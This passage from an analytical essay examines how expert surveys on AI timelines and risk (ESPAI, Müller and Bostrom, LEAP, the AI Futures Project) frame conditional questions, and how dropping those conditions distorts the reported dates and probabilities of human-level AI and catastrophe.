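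The case for this assumption is that it isolates the technical question. Machine-learning researchers know something about how hard HLMI is to build, but they have no special knowledge of the chance of a war over Taiwan. Without the assumption, a late date could come from pessimism about algorithms or about world politics, and an analyst couldn't tell which. Comparisons between survey rounds would have the same problem, since an international crisis during the survey month could push dates back even if nothing had changed in AI. With the assumption, an analyst can in principle take the technical forecast from AI researchers and the risk of disruption from people who study it.

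A government deciding whether to slow AI down also needs a conditional forecast, because it wants to know what will happen if it does nothing. A forecast that already assumed government action would make that action look less urgent.

The main objection is that people tend to drop the condition when they quote the date. In the abstract of their paper on the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues introduce the forecast with "If science continues undisrupted". Where they discuss the results, however, they write that the forecast "predicted a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047", and the caption to their graph of the HLMI forecasts also omits the condition. A reader of the whole paper will have seen it a few lines earlier, but someone who copies only the sentence or the graph will pass on an unconditional forecast that the respondents never made.

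The instruction creates a subtler problem if AI itself might cause the disruption. Suppose a respondent thinks that very capable systems could set off a war or wreck the infrastructure that science depends on. If she takes the instruction literally, she should give more weight to futures in which science survives partly because AI advanced slowly, so her conditional date could be later than her unconditional one. Probably few people reason this way in a survey they want to finish, but the possibility means that removing the clause wouldn't necessarily make everyone's dates later.

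### Asking with and without extra money

Researchers can also vary an assumption and see how the forecast dates change. Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel varied the assumption about funding in a survey at AGI-09, a conference on artificial general intelligence held in Washington in March 2009. According to *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010), eleven of the 21 participants were academics, six of them PhD students. Most of the others did research at companies or independent organisations, and the group also included a non-profit administrator and a software patent attorney. All but four of the participants were actively working on AI.

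The participants estimated when AI would reach four milestones: passing the Turing test (holding a conversation well enough to pass as human), solving problems as well as a third-grade pupil, doing Nobel-quality science, and surpassing human intelligence. They first gave dates assuming no massive additional funding, then said how the timing would change if AGI research received $100 billion a year.

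According to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, the median dates for passing the Turing test were 2020 for a 10% chance, 2040 for 50% and 2075 for 90%. Assuming more funding changed the predictions by only a few years. Many of the experts thought that progress depended on theoretical breakthroughs by a few dedicated people, which money couldn't buy. Others feared that the money would go to the wrong projects, and cited Japan's Fifth Generation programme as a well-funded failure. Several expected the funding to slow progress, because scholars would turn to making money and to administration. Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel (2011) add in their full write-up, *How long until human-level AI?*, that the experts were especially sceptical of funding concentrated on relatively few approaches.

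These people stood to gain from a larger budget, so Goertzel and colleagues consider their scepticism "very likely sincere". The sample was still small and came from one specialist conference. Because of a typing error in the questionnaire, some participants also read $1 billion instead of $100 billion, so it is difficult to say how much money the "few years" refers to.

The result seems to conflict with the 2016 finding that halving funding would have reduced progress by 40%. Both findings can hold if extra money has diminishing returns, because halving a normal budget could slow progress more than adding a vast sum would speed it up. The two groups also had different ideas of what AI needed. The AGI-09 participants were waiting for a theory, while many of the 2016 respondents had recently seen what larger datasets and faster hardware could do.

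Baum and colleagues had the same people answer under both assumptions, so differences between respondents can't explain the change. But participants could see what the researchers were comparing, and some may have used the second question to express a general opinion of big science.

### Assuming the fastest possible progress

The AI Futures Project, a small research group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, uses a much stronger assumption. Its staff make the forecasts themselves, combining a mathematical model with their personal judgement, rather than running a survey. But they had to deal with the same ambiguity as ESPAI's respondents.

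In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the group's director, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is a system so useful that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. The group hadn't settled then whether its dates allowed for a slowdown by governments. Its documentation implied that they did, but some of the forecasters explicitly assumed no slowdown. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, made their forecasts conditional on AI development "going as fast as is technically feasible". They thought this more informative than guessing how likely various degrees of slowdown were.

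Half a dozen professional forecasters interpreted their own question in two ways without noticing, so hundreds of survey respondents have surely done the same with "major negative disruption". The August wording is less ambiguous because it rules out a government-imposed pause. It is unclear whether ESPAI's wording does.

The dates then moved sharply. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". Once it exists, a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Their main new evidence was an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic was progressing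 about twice as fast as it had historically, mostly because of AI.

The condition is especially important here because the forecasters do not want it to hold. They call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. If the pause happens and no superhuman AI researcher appears in 2027, their forecast will not have been wrong. If there is only a partial slowdown, people could argue for years about whether it was "substantial".

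The condition was also dropped within days. The title of the November update says that it looks like the intelligence explosion "Will Happen in 2027 After All", and the assumption appears only in a parenthesis in the text. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Kokotajlo as saying that it "will be happening in 2027 after all", again without the condition.

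Much of the disagreement with this forecast is about the technology and would remain if everyone accepted the assumption that science continues. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and notes separately that a pause would make the wait longer. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter tasks in real work than such forecasts imply. Mother Jones reports that Anthropic had the most important evidence in METR's report redacted, so outsiders can't check it. None of these objections depends on whether governments will intervene, and a conditional forecast is supposed to separate the two issues.

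### "Think feasibility, not adoption"

ESPAI's definition of HLMI includes the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption", which is easy to confuse with the clause about science. The instruction means that respondents should date when HLMI becomes feasible, even if it is adopted later. The clause about science limits the futures they consider to those in which science continues.

A law that forbids hospitals to use robot surgeons would not change the date of HLMI, because machines could still do the surgery better and more cheaply, which is all the definition requires. But a law against training the AI system that would control such a robot would delay HLMI, because the machine wouldn't exist. The feasibility instruction doesn't tell respondents to ignore this second law, so they have to decide whether the clause about science does.

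A voluntary pause is harder to classify. In ESPAI's questions on narrow tasks, a task counts as feasible if it could be done within a year, so it would count even if a company could finish a system in six months but decided to wait. The HLMI definition has no such rule, and its requirement that machines "can accomplish" every task could refer to machines that exist or machines that somebody could soon build.

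The two instructions also call for different corrections. A forecast of when employers will replace workers has to add the time that adoption takes. If that is ten years, the date by which the invented respondent gives even odds moves from 2045 to 2055. An unconditional forecast has to allow for the chance of disruption, which lowers the probability for every year and may keep the curve from ever reaching 90%.

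## What does a date mean when the question assumes arrival before 2100?

In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel, LEAP, when AGI would arrive, assuming it arrives before 2100. The median answer was 2050. The panelists also estimated the probability that AGI will arrive before 2100, and the median was 80%. ESPAI's respondents, who are told to assume that science continues, never say how likely they think that is. Someone who gave both of LEAP's median answers would put the chance of AGI at 40% by 2050 and 50% by about 2058.

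### The question and its results

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Panelists gave the probability that more than half of LEAP's panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the year they expected this to happen, if it does.

In LEAP, AGI means a commercially available AI system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. The benchmark is human performance in 2025, and the system must cost no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labor. ESPAI's HLMI is harder in some ways, because it includes physical work and requires machines to be cheaper than people, but it only has to be feasible, not commercially available.

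A footnote in the same report instead defines the milestone as the first year in which a commercial AI system beats "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. This definition raises the standard from a very good professional to the best one, and omits the cost limit and the requirement that the panel agree. The Institute presents its results under the longer definition, so anyone who copies the footnote's definition attaches 2050 to a different milestone.

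Assuming the panel agrees before 2100, the experts' median forecast was a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters, who were unusually accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments, also put the chance of agreement before 2100 at 80%, and their median year was 2047.

The years 2039 and 2065 show how unsure a typical expert is, not how far the experts disagree with one another. Where LEAP asks for a range, each panelist gives 25%, 50% and 75% points, and the published years are presumably the median answers for each point. The 2039 figure therefore doesn't mean that a quarter of the experts expect AGI by then.

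LEAP's experts are a more varied group than the published researchers ESPAI surveys. *Introducing LEAP*, the Institute's announcement, reports that in November 2025 the panel had 119 people working on AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry and 68 economists. This variety may matter less than expected. When the Institute compared these groups' answers to earlier questions about AI progress, only 32 of 408 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, not much more than chance alone would produce.

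The condition is easy to miss. The Institute's own heading for these results reports that most experts expect AGI this century, then gives 2050 as the median forecast without mentioning that the date assumes they are right. A reader who skims it could conclude that AGI has even odds of arriving by 2050. The Institute states the assumption two paragraphs later.

### Converting one person's answers

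Imagine one panelist whose answers match the experts' medians. Her unconditional forecast for any year before 2100 is a simple product:

P(AGI by 2050) = P(AGI before 2100) × P(AGI by 2050, if before 2100) = 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%

Unlike the conversion for ESPAI, this one needs no second term, since AGI that doesn't arrive before 2100 can't arrive by 2050.

| By the end of | If AGI arrives before 2100 | Unconditional |
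|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2099 | 100% | 80% |

Her unconditional 50% date is the year in which her conditional curve reaches 62.5% (0.5 ÷ 0.8). That is halfway between the 50% she gives for 2050 and the 75% she gives for 2065, so a straight line puts the date in 2057 or 2058. A curve that flattens as it rises would reach that level slightly sooner. She has no unconditional 90% date this century, because she gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100.

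How far the date moves depends on the probability she gives to arrival before 2100. The next table keeps her conditional dates and changes only that probability, again using straight lines between the points.

| Chance of AGI before 2100 | 50% date if AGI arrives before 2100 | Chance of AGI by 2050 | Unconditional 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2050 | 49.5% | 2050 |
| 80% | 2050 | 40% | About 2058 |
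| 60% | 2050 | 30% | About 2077 |
| 50% | 2050 | 25% | End of the century |
| 5% | 2050 | 2.5% | None before 2100 |

A list of conditional dates would show "2050" for all five people, even though one is almost certain that AGI is coming this century and another is almost certain that it isn't.

### Multiplying the panel's medians

The 40% chance of AGI by 2050 is the product of two medians, and it may not be the median of the experts' individual forecasts, because the expert with the median probability and the expert with the median date are probably different people. An example with three invented panelists shows this.

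| Panelist | AGI before 2100 | AGI by 2050, if before 2100 | AGI by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 30% | 27% |
| B | 80% | 90% | 72% |
| C | 40% | 50% | 20% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 27% |

Multiplying the two medians gives 40%, but the median of the panelists' own forecasts is 27%. Multiplying can also give too low a figure. If A and C swap their answers in the middle column, A's forecast rises to 45% and C's falls to 12%. The medians of the two questions are still 80% and 50%, so their product is still 40%, but the median forecast for 2050 is now 45%.

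The shortcut works if the panelists rank in the same order on both questions, so that those who are surest AGI will arrive also expect it soonest. That seems plausible as a general tendency, so 40% may be a fair guess for LEAP. The Institute has the individual answers and could settle this by multiplying each person's two numbers before taking the median.

A conditional median also gives every panelist the same weight, however likely they think AGI is before 2100. Suppose a sceptic thinks that present methods will either produce AGI within a few years or fail for good. She might give AGI a 5% chance of arriving before 2100 and name 2031 as the date if it does. A colleague who is 99% sure that AGI will arrive by 2100 but expects slow progress might name 2070. The sceptic's answer pulls the panel's conditional date earlier, even though she thinks AGI probably won't arrive before 2100.

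For the same reason, a conditional date can move later when somebody becomes more optimistic. Suppose a panelist puts 25% on arrival by 2040, another 25% on 2040 to 2070, and nothing after that. Her chance of AGI before 2100 is 50%, and her conditional median is 2040. She then decides that later arrival is possible and adds 30% for 2070 to 2100. Her chance of AGI before 2100 is now 80%, and half of that is 40%, which her curve reaches in about 2058. Her conditional median has moved 18 years later even though she hasn't lowered her probability for any year. If LEAP repeats the question, a change in the date will be hard to interpret without the change in the probability.

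### A probability instead of a "never" box

LEAP respondents first give a probability, which distinguishes mild sceptics from convinced ones, whereas a "never" box groups them together. Everyone can also answer the second question, because it asks them to assume arrival before 2100.

Because the question stops at 2100, a panelist who is certain that AGI will arrive in 2120 should answer 0%, and so should one who thinks AGI is impossible. The 20% that the median expert doesn't assign to arrival by 2100 therefore covers both late arrival and no arrival. It should also cover wars and other disasters, because the wording that the Forecasting Research Institute reports includes no instruction to assume that science continues. Müller and Bostrom's form, which offered years up to 5000, could distinguish 2120 from "never", but only if a respondent's probability of arrival reached one of the three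 stated levels.

The two designs can make the same belief look quite different. Someone who gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100 would have had to answer Müller and Bostrom's 90% question with a year after 2100 or with "never". The median answer to that question was 2075. The milestones and the respondents differ, so this doesn't prove that experts have become less sure. But a reader who compared only the 50% dates, 2040 in the older survey and 2050 in the newer one, would miss that the newer date assumes AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert considers 80% likely.

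LEAP has used the two-part design for other events. In its ninth wave (May and June 2026), panelists estimated the chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a median of 62% for experts and 70% for superforecasters. Both groups gave a 25% chance that such an event, if it occurs, will happen by 2031, and a 50% chance that it will happen by 2035.

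The experts and superforecasters gave the same conditional dates, but comparing only those dates would miss a difference between the groups. A person who gave the experts' median answers would put the chance of arrival by 2035 at 31%, while one who gave the superforecasters' median answers would put it at 35%. With linear interpolation between 2035 and 2050, the unconditional 50% date is about 2044 for the experts and about 2041 for the superforecasters.

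The same report also includes a one-part question about when the US, UK or EU will restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gives this a 50% chance by 2030. This estimate is unconditional, unlike the "50% by 2035" for the harmful event, although the two are written the same way.

### Forecasting what a panel will say

LEAP's panelists forecast when a majority of panelists will agree that AGI exists. That agreement could come before AGI arrives, long after it arrives, or even if AGI never arrives.

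The Institute has a good reason for asking this way, because it wants to score its forecasters and no instrument can detect the arrival of AGI. In the Cybernews poll, more than a fifth of the researchers said that AGI already existed, while most of the others thought it was still to come. A rule that accepts the panel's verdict lets the Institute say whose forecast was right, even if researchers never agree on whether AGI has arrived.

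Other LEAP questions rely less on a verdict. One asks whether AI will solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of open questions in mathematics. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the answer depends first on credible reports from the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes. If the dispute is about how much the AI contributed, a majority of five specialists decides. The solution itself is a matter of public record, so the specialists judge only the AI's share in it.

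A forecaster who thinks the panel might be wrong has to allow for that. Let *p* be her probability that AGI will arrive, and suppose she thinks the panel has a chance *e* of reaching the wrong verdict, whichever way the truth lies. Then:

P(panel says AGI exists) = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = p + e(1 − 2p)

If a forecaster gives AGI an 80% chance and the panel a 10% chance of error, her answer should be 74%. If she gives AGI a 23% chance, it should be about 28%. Doubt about the panel moves her answer towards 50% in both cases. Over 75 years, however, the errors may not balance, since a single majority declaring too early that AGI has arrived seems enough to resolve the question as yes.

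The date needs a similar correction. If the panel takes five years to recognise AGI, a forecast that it will give its verdict in 2050 implies that the machine will arrive in 2045. The panel could well be slow, because the definition covers every non-physical occupation and panelists would need evidence about fields they don't know. But they might also declare AGI too soon after seeing an impressive product.

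It is also unclear who will be on the panel by then. One LEAP question will be decided by a survey in January 2031. The Institute has said that it will reweight the answers if the mix of experts has changed, or recruit a similar panel if necessary. A judgment in 2050 would presumably come from people who have not yet joined, so a forecaster has to guess their standards as well as how the technology will develop.

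### The dispute over three scenarios

Relying on a panel's verdict caused more serious trouble in LEAP's first wave, in the summer of 2025. Panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030, then predicted what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at that time, choose each one "as best matching the general level of AI progress". On average, they predicted 23% for rapid and 28% for slow, which leaves 49% for moderate.

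When the Institute published these results on 10 November 2025, it reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress. Four days later, Yarrow Bouchard posted *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site. Bouchard (2025) first criticised the choice of scenarios and then, as the discussion went on, the way the Institute had reported the numbers.

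#### The lowest option

Even the "slow" scenario describes considerable progress. By the end of 2030, AI can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours. It can make a three-minute song that listeners would rate as highly as a major label's, and do well-defined one-hour tasks as well as a competent assistant. In some modern homes, robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher, with occasional help.

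Bouchard thought the "slow" scenario described "either nearly AGI or AGI outright". Panelists who expected much less had no option that matched their view, and the label "slow" might suggest to everyone else that this was the least they should expect. Bouchard wanted the lowest scenario to be one in which AI more or less stagnates, and later pointed out that forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus, who are generally optimistic about AI, did not expect a reliable general household robot until mid-2032.

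Benjamin Tereick, who disclosed that he had recommended a major grant to the Institute, replied that "best matching" resolves this, because "slow" is still the closest scenario if progress falls short of all three. He also thought that most of the slow scenario was close to what AI could already do in 2025. He argued that if the wording had misled people badly, their answers here should be inconsistent with their answers to other questions that allow very low forecasts, and he doubted that they were.

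One such question is how AI's impact by 2040 will compare with that of earlier technologies. According to *Introducing LEAP*, experts gave only a 15% chance that AI would matter no more than a "technology of the year" such as the video recorder. This partly supports Tereick, since few panelists seem to have been silent pessimists. But the question is about 2040, so a panelist could expect stagnation until 2030 and still give that outcome a low probability.

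Connacher Murphy, one of the white paper's authors, defended the three scenarios as a compromise, because more options would have meant more reading and tired respondents give worse answers. The Institute had tried a version with a section on current capabilities and decided against the extra length. Murphy added that some people held the opposite view to Bouchard's, that the slow scenario had already come true. Another forum user found this hard to believe, given the list of things AI would have to do.

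That disagreement is itself a problem, because the same 28% reflects different expectations if one panelist reads "slow" as no change and another reads it as near-AGI.

Nobody can tell from these data how much the lowest option influenced the answers, because every panelist saw the same three scenarios. Bouchard made this point with an example from the Institute's own work. In a 2023 survey, people who gave the risk of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage had a median of 5%. When they were asked for odds of one in some number, with lightning strikes and similar events as examples, the median was one in 15 million. Murphy fairly replied that tiny probabilities are especially difficult, but agreed that framing matters and said that LEAP was testing it.

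#### Shares reported as probabilities

The other objection was that a share of panelists is not a probability. Bouchard compared it with an election, where a candidate who is forecast to win 55% of the vote could have far more than a 55% chance of winning.

Bouchard also imagined asking what percentage of volcanologists in 2050 will say that a certain Icelandic volcano has erupted. Nearly all of them will say so if it has, and almost none will if it hasn't. So someone who thinks an eruption is 51% likely should apparently answer 100%, and someone who thinks it is 49% likely should answer 0%.

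Whether that is right depends on how the Institute scores the answers. If the penalty is the size of the error, the best answer is the median of the possible results, and Bouchard is correct. If the penalty is the square of the error, the best answer is their average, which is 51% in the first case and 49% in the second. The blogger titotal reports in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* that LEAP uses the square. In that case, if the panel were certain to be unanimous and correct, the best answer would equal the forecaster's probability, and the Institute's original wording would have done no harm.

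Real panels split, though, and then the numbers separate. Suppose a panelist gives rapid progress a 23% chance. She expects 85% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 20% to choose it if it doesn't. (These are rounded versions of titotal's figures, which ignore the moderate scenario for simplicity.) The best answer under squared errors is:

0.23 × 85% + 0.77 × 20% = 35%

If the Institute reported this 35% as her probability of rapid progress, it would overstate her belief by half. The overstatement would be larger for someone who answers 23%, whose probability of rapid progress is below 5% on the same assumptions about the panel. The 85% and 20% are invented, so the example doesn't estimate what LEAP's experts believe, but it shows how little we can infer from the published 23%.

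That calculation also assumes that panelists answered the question as written. The question and its scenarios filled three and a half pages, and nothing at the end reminded panelists what the numbers meant. David Mathers, a superforecaster who took part, said on the forum that he had misread it. As titotal observes, the Institute's own report confused a panelist's probability of rapid progress, the probability that the panel would choose "rapid", and the share of the panel that would choose it. Many respondents probably confused them too. If most of them gave their own probability of rapid progress, the original headline happened to be accurate.

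Ezra Karger, who also helped write the white paper, defended asking about the panel. A stubborn person might say "rapid" whatever happens, but could still forecast honestly what his colleagues will say, and the Institute can reward him for accuracy. But titotal objects that one number cannot separate a belief about AI from a belief about the panel. A 50% answer could come from someone who trusts the panel and thinks rapid progress is a coin toss, or from someone who thinks the panel will answer at random.

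Karger also said that each of the report's five main findings rested on several pieces of evidence, and that this point did not affect them much. The critics largely accepted that. But the 23% was one of the few figures about AI progress in general, and people often quote that kind of figure by itself.

By 2 December 2025 the Institute had changed the white paper and the announcement to say that the average expert thinks 23% of LEAP panelists "will say" that the world most closely mirrors the rapid scenario. The old wording, "a 23% chance", remains in a copy of *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* on another website and in an automatic summary posted beneath the corrected announcement. The new wording matches the question, but readers can't tell from it which question the panelists had in mind when they answered.

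As a remedy, titotal proposes asking panelists for their own probability of each scenario, even though nobody can score it, and adding a question about the panel that can be scored. LEAP's AGI question partly solves the problem because it asks for the probability of a majority verdict, so respondents can't confuse a probability with a share. But it doesn't ask for panelists' own views on whether AGI will exist.

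Surveys can ask respondents directly for their own probabilities. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) did this in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asking economists and other groups about three scenarios that closely match LEAP's. The average economist gave a 61.4% probability to moderate or rapid progress combined, while LEAP's average expert expected 72% of panelists to choose one of those two scenarios. The surveys had different respondents, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of asking about a panel. Bouchard's objection to the lowest option also applies to the newer survey, because the slow scenario still has AI doing half of all day-long freelance software jobs.

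## What can be learned from questions that assume human-level machines already exist?

LEAP asks its panelists to assume that AGI will arrive and to predict when. Other survey questions make the same assumption but ask what would happen next. A respondent who gives HLMI a 5% chance of ever existing and one who gives it a 95% chance must both describe a world in which it exists.

### The years after HLMI

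Müller and Bostrom told respondents to assume "that such HLMI will at some point exist". Respondents then gave the probability that, within 2 years and within 30 years of that point, there would be "machine intelligence that greatly surpasses the performance of every human in most professions". The median answers were 10% for 2 years and 75% for 30 years.

ESPAI has a similar pair of questions. Its HLMI already does every task better than human workers, so the pair is about a machine vastly better than people in all professions. Another pair is about a dramatic increase in the pace of technological progress worldwide. The table gives the medians from Müller and Bostrom and from Grace and colleagues.

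| Survey | What might follow HLMI | Within 2 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, all groups | Machines that greatly surpass every human in most professions | 10% | 75% |
| Müller and Bostrom, TOP100 only | The same | 5% | 50% |
| ESPAI 2016 | Machines vastly better than humans in all professions | 10% | 50% |
| ESPAI 2023 | The same | 10% | 60% |
| ESPAI 2016 and 2023 | Dramatically faster technological progress | 20% | 80% |

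Respondents from the AGI conferences, whose median was 90%, did much to raise the overall figure to 75%. The most-cited authors gave 5% and 50%, very close to the 10% and 50% in the 2016 ESPAI, although the two surveys define the starting point and the next step differently.

Each pair of answers gives two points on a cumulative curve that starts when HLMI arrives, so converting them to calendar dates also requires the respondent's forecast for HLMI. Suppose a respondent gives HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2047 and, whenever it arrives, a 60% chance that vastly better machines follow within 30 years. Her answers imply at least a 30% chance of such machines by 2077. The chance could be higher because HLMI might also arrive after 2047 and still lead to them by then.

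ESPAI also asks directly about an "intelligence explosion". *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), based on interviews with 25 leading researchers, defines this as AI developing more advanced AI, which then does the same faster and better, so that capabilities grow exponentially. ESPAI presents the argument that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, their improvements will speed up further progress, including in AI, and that this loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster in less than five years. When asked how likely this argument is to be broadly correct, the median respondent in 2022 and 2023 answered "about even chance", meaning 41–60%. That is compatible with the table's 20% for two years and 80% for thirty years, since five years lies between them.

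Unlike this question, the questions about 2 and 30 years assume that HLMI comes before the acceleration. This is a weakness because the feedback loop only needs AI that can do research, while ESPAI's HLMI must also master every physical task. Progress could therefore speed up years before HLMI exists. A respondent who expects this might answer close to 100%, because progress will be very fast by then, or close to 0%, because the increase will already have happened.

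### If the respondent thinks HLMI is impossible

The usual definition of conditional probability is a ratio:

P(explosion, if HLMI) = P(explosion and HLMI) ÷ P(HLMI)

If someone gives HLMI no chance at all, both numbers on the right are zero, and zero divided by zero is undefined, so her other probabilities don't determine an answer. She has to imagine that HLMI exists and judge what would follow.

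Some questions have good answers even when their condition looks impossible. In *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be* (2003), Alan Hájek discusses a point chosen at random on the Earth's surface. The probability that it falls exactly on the equator is zero, yet if it does, the chance that it is in the western hemisphere is one half, because the globe is symmetric. A sceptic has no comparable basis for estimating how quickly an imaginary machine would improve itself, and if she thinks the idea of HLMI is incoherent, she may not be able to imagine it at all.

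Few respondents are in quite this position. On the count given earlier, only two of Müller and Bostrom's 170 replies put the eventual chance of HLMI below 10%, although many more ticked "No method will ever contribute to this aim". The ratio is defined for anyone who allows even a 1% chance, but a respondent that doubtful has probably never thought hard about the futures in which HLMI exists.

### Learning that HLMI has arrived, or supposing it

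A sceptic who learned that HLMI had arrived would change many of her other beliefs. If she had thought that present methods could never produce it, and a company then used them to do so, she would have to conclude that intelligence is easier to build than she had believed, and she might expect further gains to come easily too. But if she merely supposes that HLMI exists, she may still believe that intelligence is as difficult to build as she had thought, and expect the next step to take decades.

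A standard philosophical example of the difference between learning something and supposing it comes from a 1970 paper by Ernest Adams. If we learned that Oswald did not shoot Kennedy, we would conclude that somebody else did. If we suppose that Oswald had not shot him, we may well think that Kennedy would have survived. The surveys' wording, that HLMI "will at some point exist", is closer to learning a fact about the future, but respondents are not told how much to revise their other beliefs.

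They also have to decide when the imagined arrival happens, because the date affects the answer. HLMI in 2030 would almost certainly be a descendant of today's systems, built by companies that could add a great deal of computing power within two years. HLMI in 2130 might depend on a method nobody has thought of yet, and might come after decades of slow improvement that had used up the easy gains. Some people would argue instead that computers will be so plentiful by 2130 that a new method could immediately run on an enormous scale.

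Suppose HLMI can arrive only in 2030 or 2130, if it arrives at all. Two researchers agree that the chance of vastly better machines within two years of its arrival is 40% if it arrives in 2030 and 5% if it arrives in 2130. The first thinks that HLMI, if it arrives, has a 90% chance of arriving in 2030, so her answer should be 0.9 × 40% + 0.1 × 5%, or 36.5%. The second puts that chance at only 10%, so his answer should be 8.5%. Their answers differ by 28 percentage points only because they disagree about when HLMI will arrive.

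The date when respondents expect HLMI to arrive may not influence their answers much. Between the 2016 and 2023 rounds of ESPAI, the year by which HLMI was given a 50% chance of arriving moved from 2061 to 2047, but the median answers about the two years after HLMI did not change. Perhaps respondents picture the same generic arrival whatever date they expect. A surveyor could test this by randomly assigning respondents different arrival dates to imagine.

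### From a conditional risk to an overall one

Both ESPAI and Müller and Bostrom's survey also ask how good or bad HLMI's long-run effect on humanity would be. Respondents assume that HLMI will exist and divide 100% among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad". ESPAI gives human extinction as an example of an extremely bad outcome, and Müller and Bostrom's form adds "existential catastrophe" in brackets.

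In the 2023 ESPAI, the median probability for an "extremely bad" outcome was 5% and the mean was 9%. The median for "extremely good" was 10%, down from 20% in 2016, and 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. These answers all assume that HLMI exists. Estimating the overall chance of a catastrophe caused by HLMI requires multiplying the probability of an extremely bad outcome by the chance that HLMI will exist, as with LEAP's dates.

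Suppose three people each put the danger at 10% when told to assume HLMI exists. If they give HLMI a 90%, 50% and 2% chance of ever existing, their overall estimates of the danger are 9%, 5% and 0.2%. A chart of their answers would make the third person look as worried as the first, even though the third considers the danger remote.

Müller and Bostrom leave out the assumption that HLMI exists when they state their conclusion. They write that the experts gave a 31% probability that "this development" turns out bad or extremely bad for humanity. The 31% is the sum of two mean answers, 13% for "on balance bad" and 18% for "extremely bad", both of which assume HLMI. The sentence before it is about superintelligence, so a reader would also think that the 31% refers to superintelligence, which the question didn't mention.

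The missing assumption makes little difference here because most of the sample was confident that HLMI would arrive. If we take the middle of each range in the earlier count of "never" answers, the average chance of HLMI is about 89%, which reduces the 31% to about 28%. The choice of respondents matters more. The PT-AI and AGI groups each gave the two bad outcomes a combined probability of at least 35%, compared with 19% from the Greek association and 21% from the most-cited authors.

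In the abstract of the 2023 ESPAI paper, Grace and colleagues report that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction, "depending on how we asked". The 38% comes from the only one of these questions that assumes HLMI.

### ESPAI's extinction questions

These other questions ask for the chance that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Respondents do not have to assume that HLMI will exist, so those who think it won't should give a lower figure.

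Each respondent gets one of three versions of the question at random. The first has no further conditions. The second specifies a cause, "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The third, new in 2023, adds "within the next 100 years". The table combines results from Grace and colleagues with medians from AI Impacts.

| Question | Assumes HLMI? | Median, 2022 | Median, 2023 | Gave at least 10%, 2023 |
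|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI has extremely bad effects | Yes | 5% | 5% | 38% |
| AI causes extinction or disempowerment | No | 5% | 5% | 47% |
| The same, through inability to control AI | No | 10% | 10% | 51% |
| The same, within 100 years | No | Not asked | 5% | 41% |

Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so the second version should not get a higher answer than the first, but it did in both rounds. The medians make the difference look larger than it is, because respondents favour round numbers such as 5% and 10%. In 2023, 47% of respondents gave at least 10% for the first version and 51% did for the second. A gap of four points could easily be chance in samples of this size, but it was enough to move the median from one round number to the next. If the effect is real, the wording may explain it, since "future advanced AI systems" sounds as though such systems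 will certainly exist.

As expected, the 100-year limit lowered the answers. The mean was 14.4%, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), compared with 16.2% without the limit. Taken at face value, these figures put nearly nine-tenths of the risk within the next century. One commenter on *ai impacts survey december 2023 edition*, a post on the forum LessWrong, thought it logically possible but far-fetched that much of the risk lay later than that.

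The question that assumes HLMI got the lowest answers, which is harder to explain. Its mean was 9%, well below the 16.2% for the first extinction question, and nearly all respondents answered both kinds of question. If only HLMI could cause such a catastrophe, assuming that it exists should raise the probability. "Extremely bad" is also a broader category than extinction or something similar. Some respondents may think that weaker AI could cause extinction before HLMI arrives. The LessWrong commenter suggested that some people may regard severe disempowerment as good. The format probably matters too. Craig Fox and Robert Clemen (2005) found that people tend to spread probability too evenly over whatever options a form lists. With five outcomes, this pulls each answer towards 20%, whereas a question about a single event has two implicit outcomes, so the pull is towards 50%.

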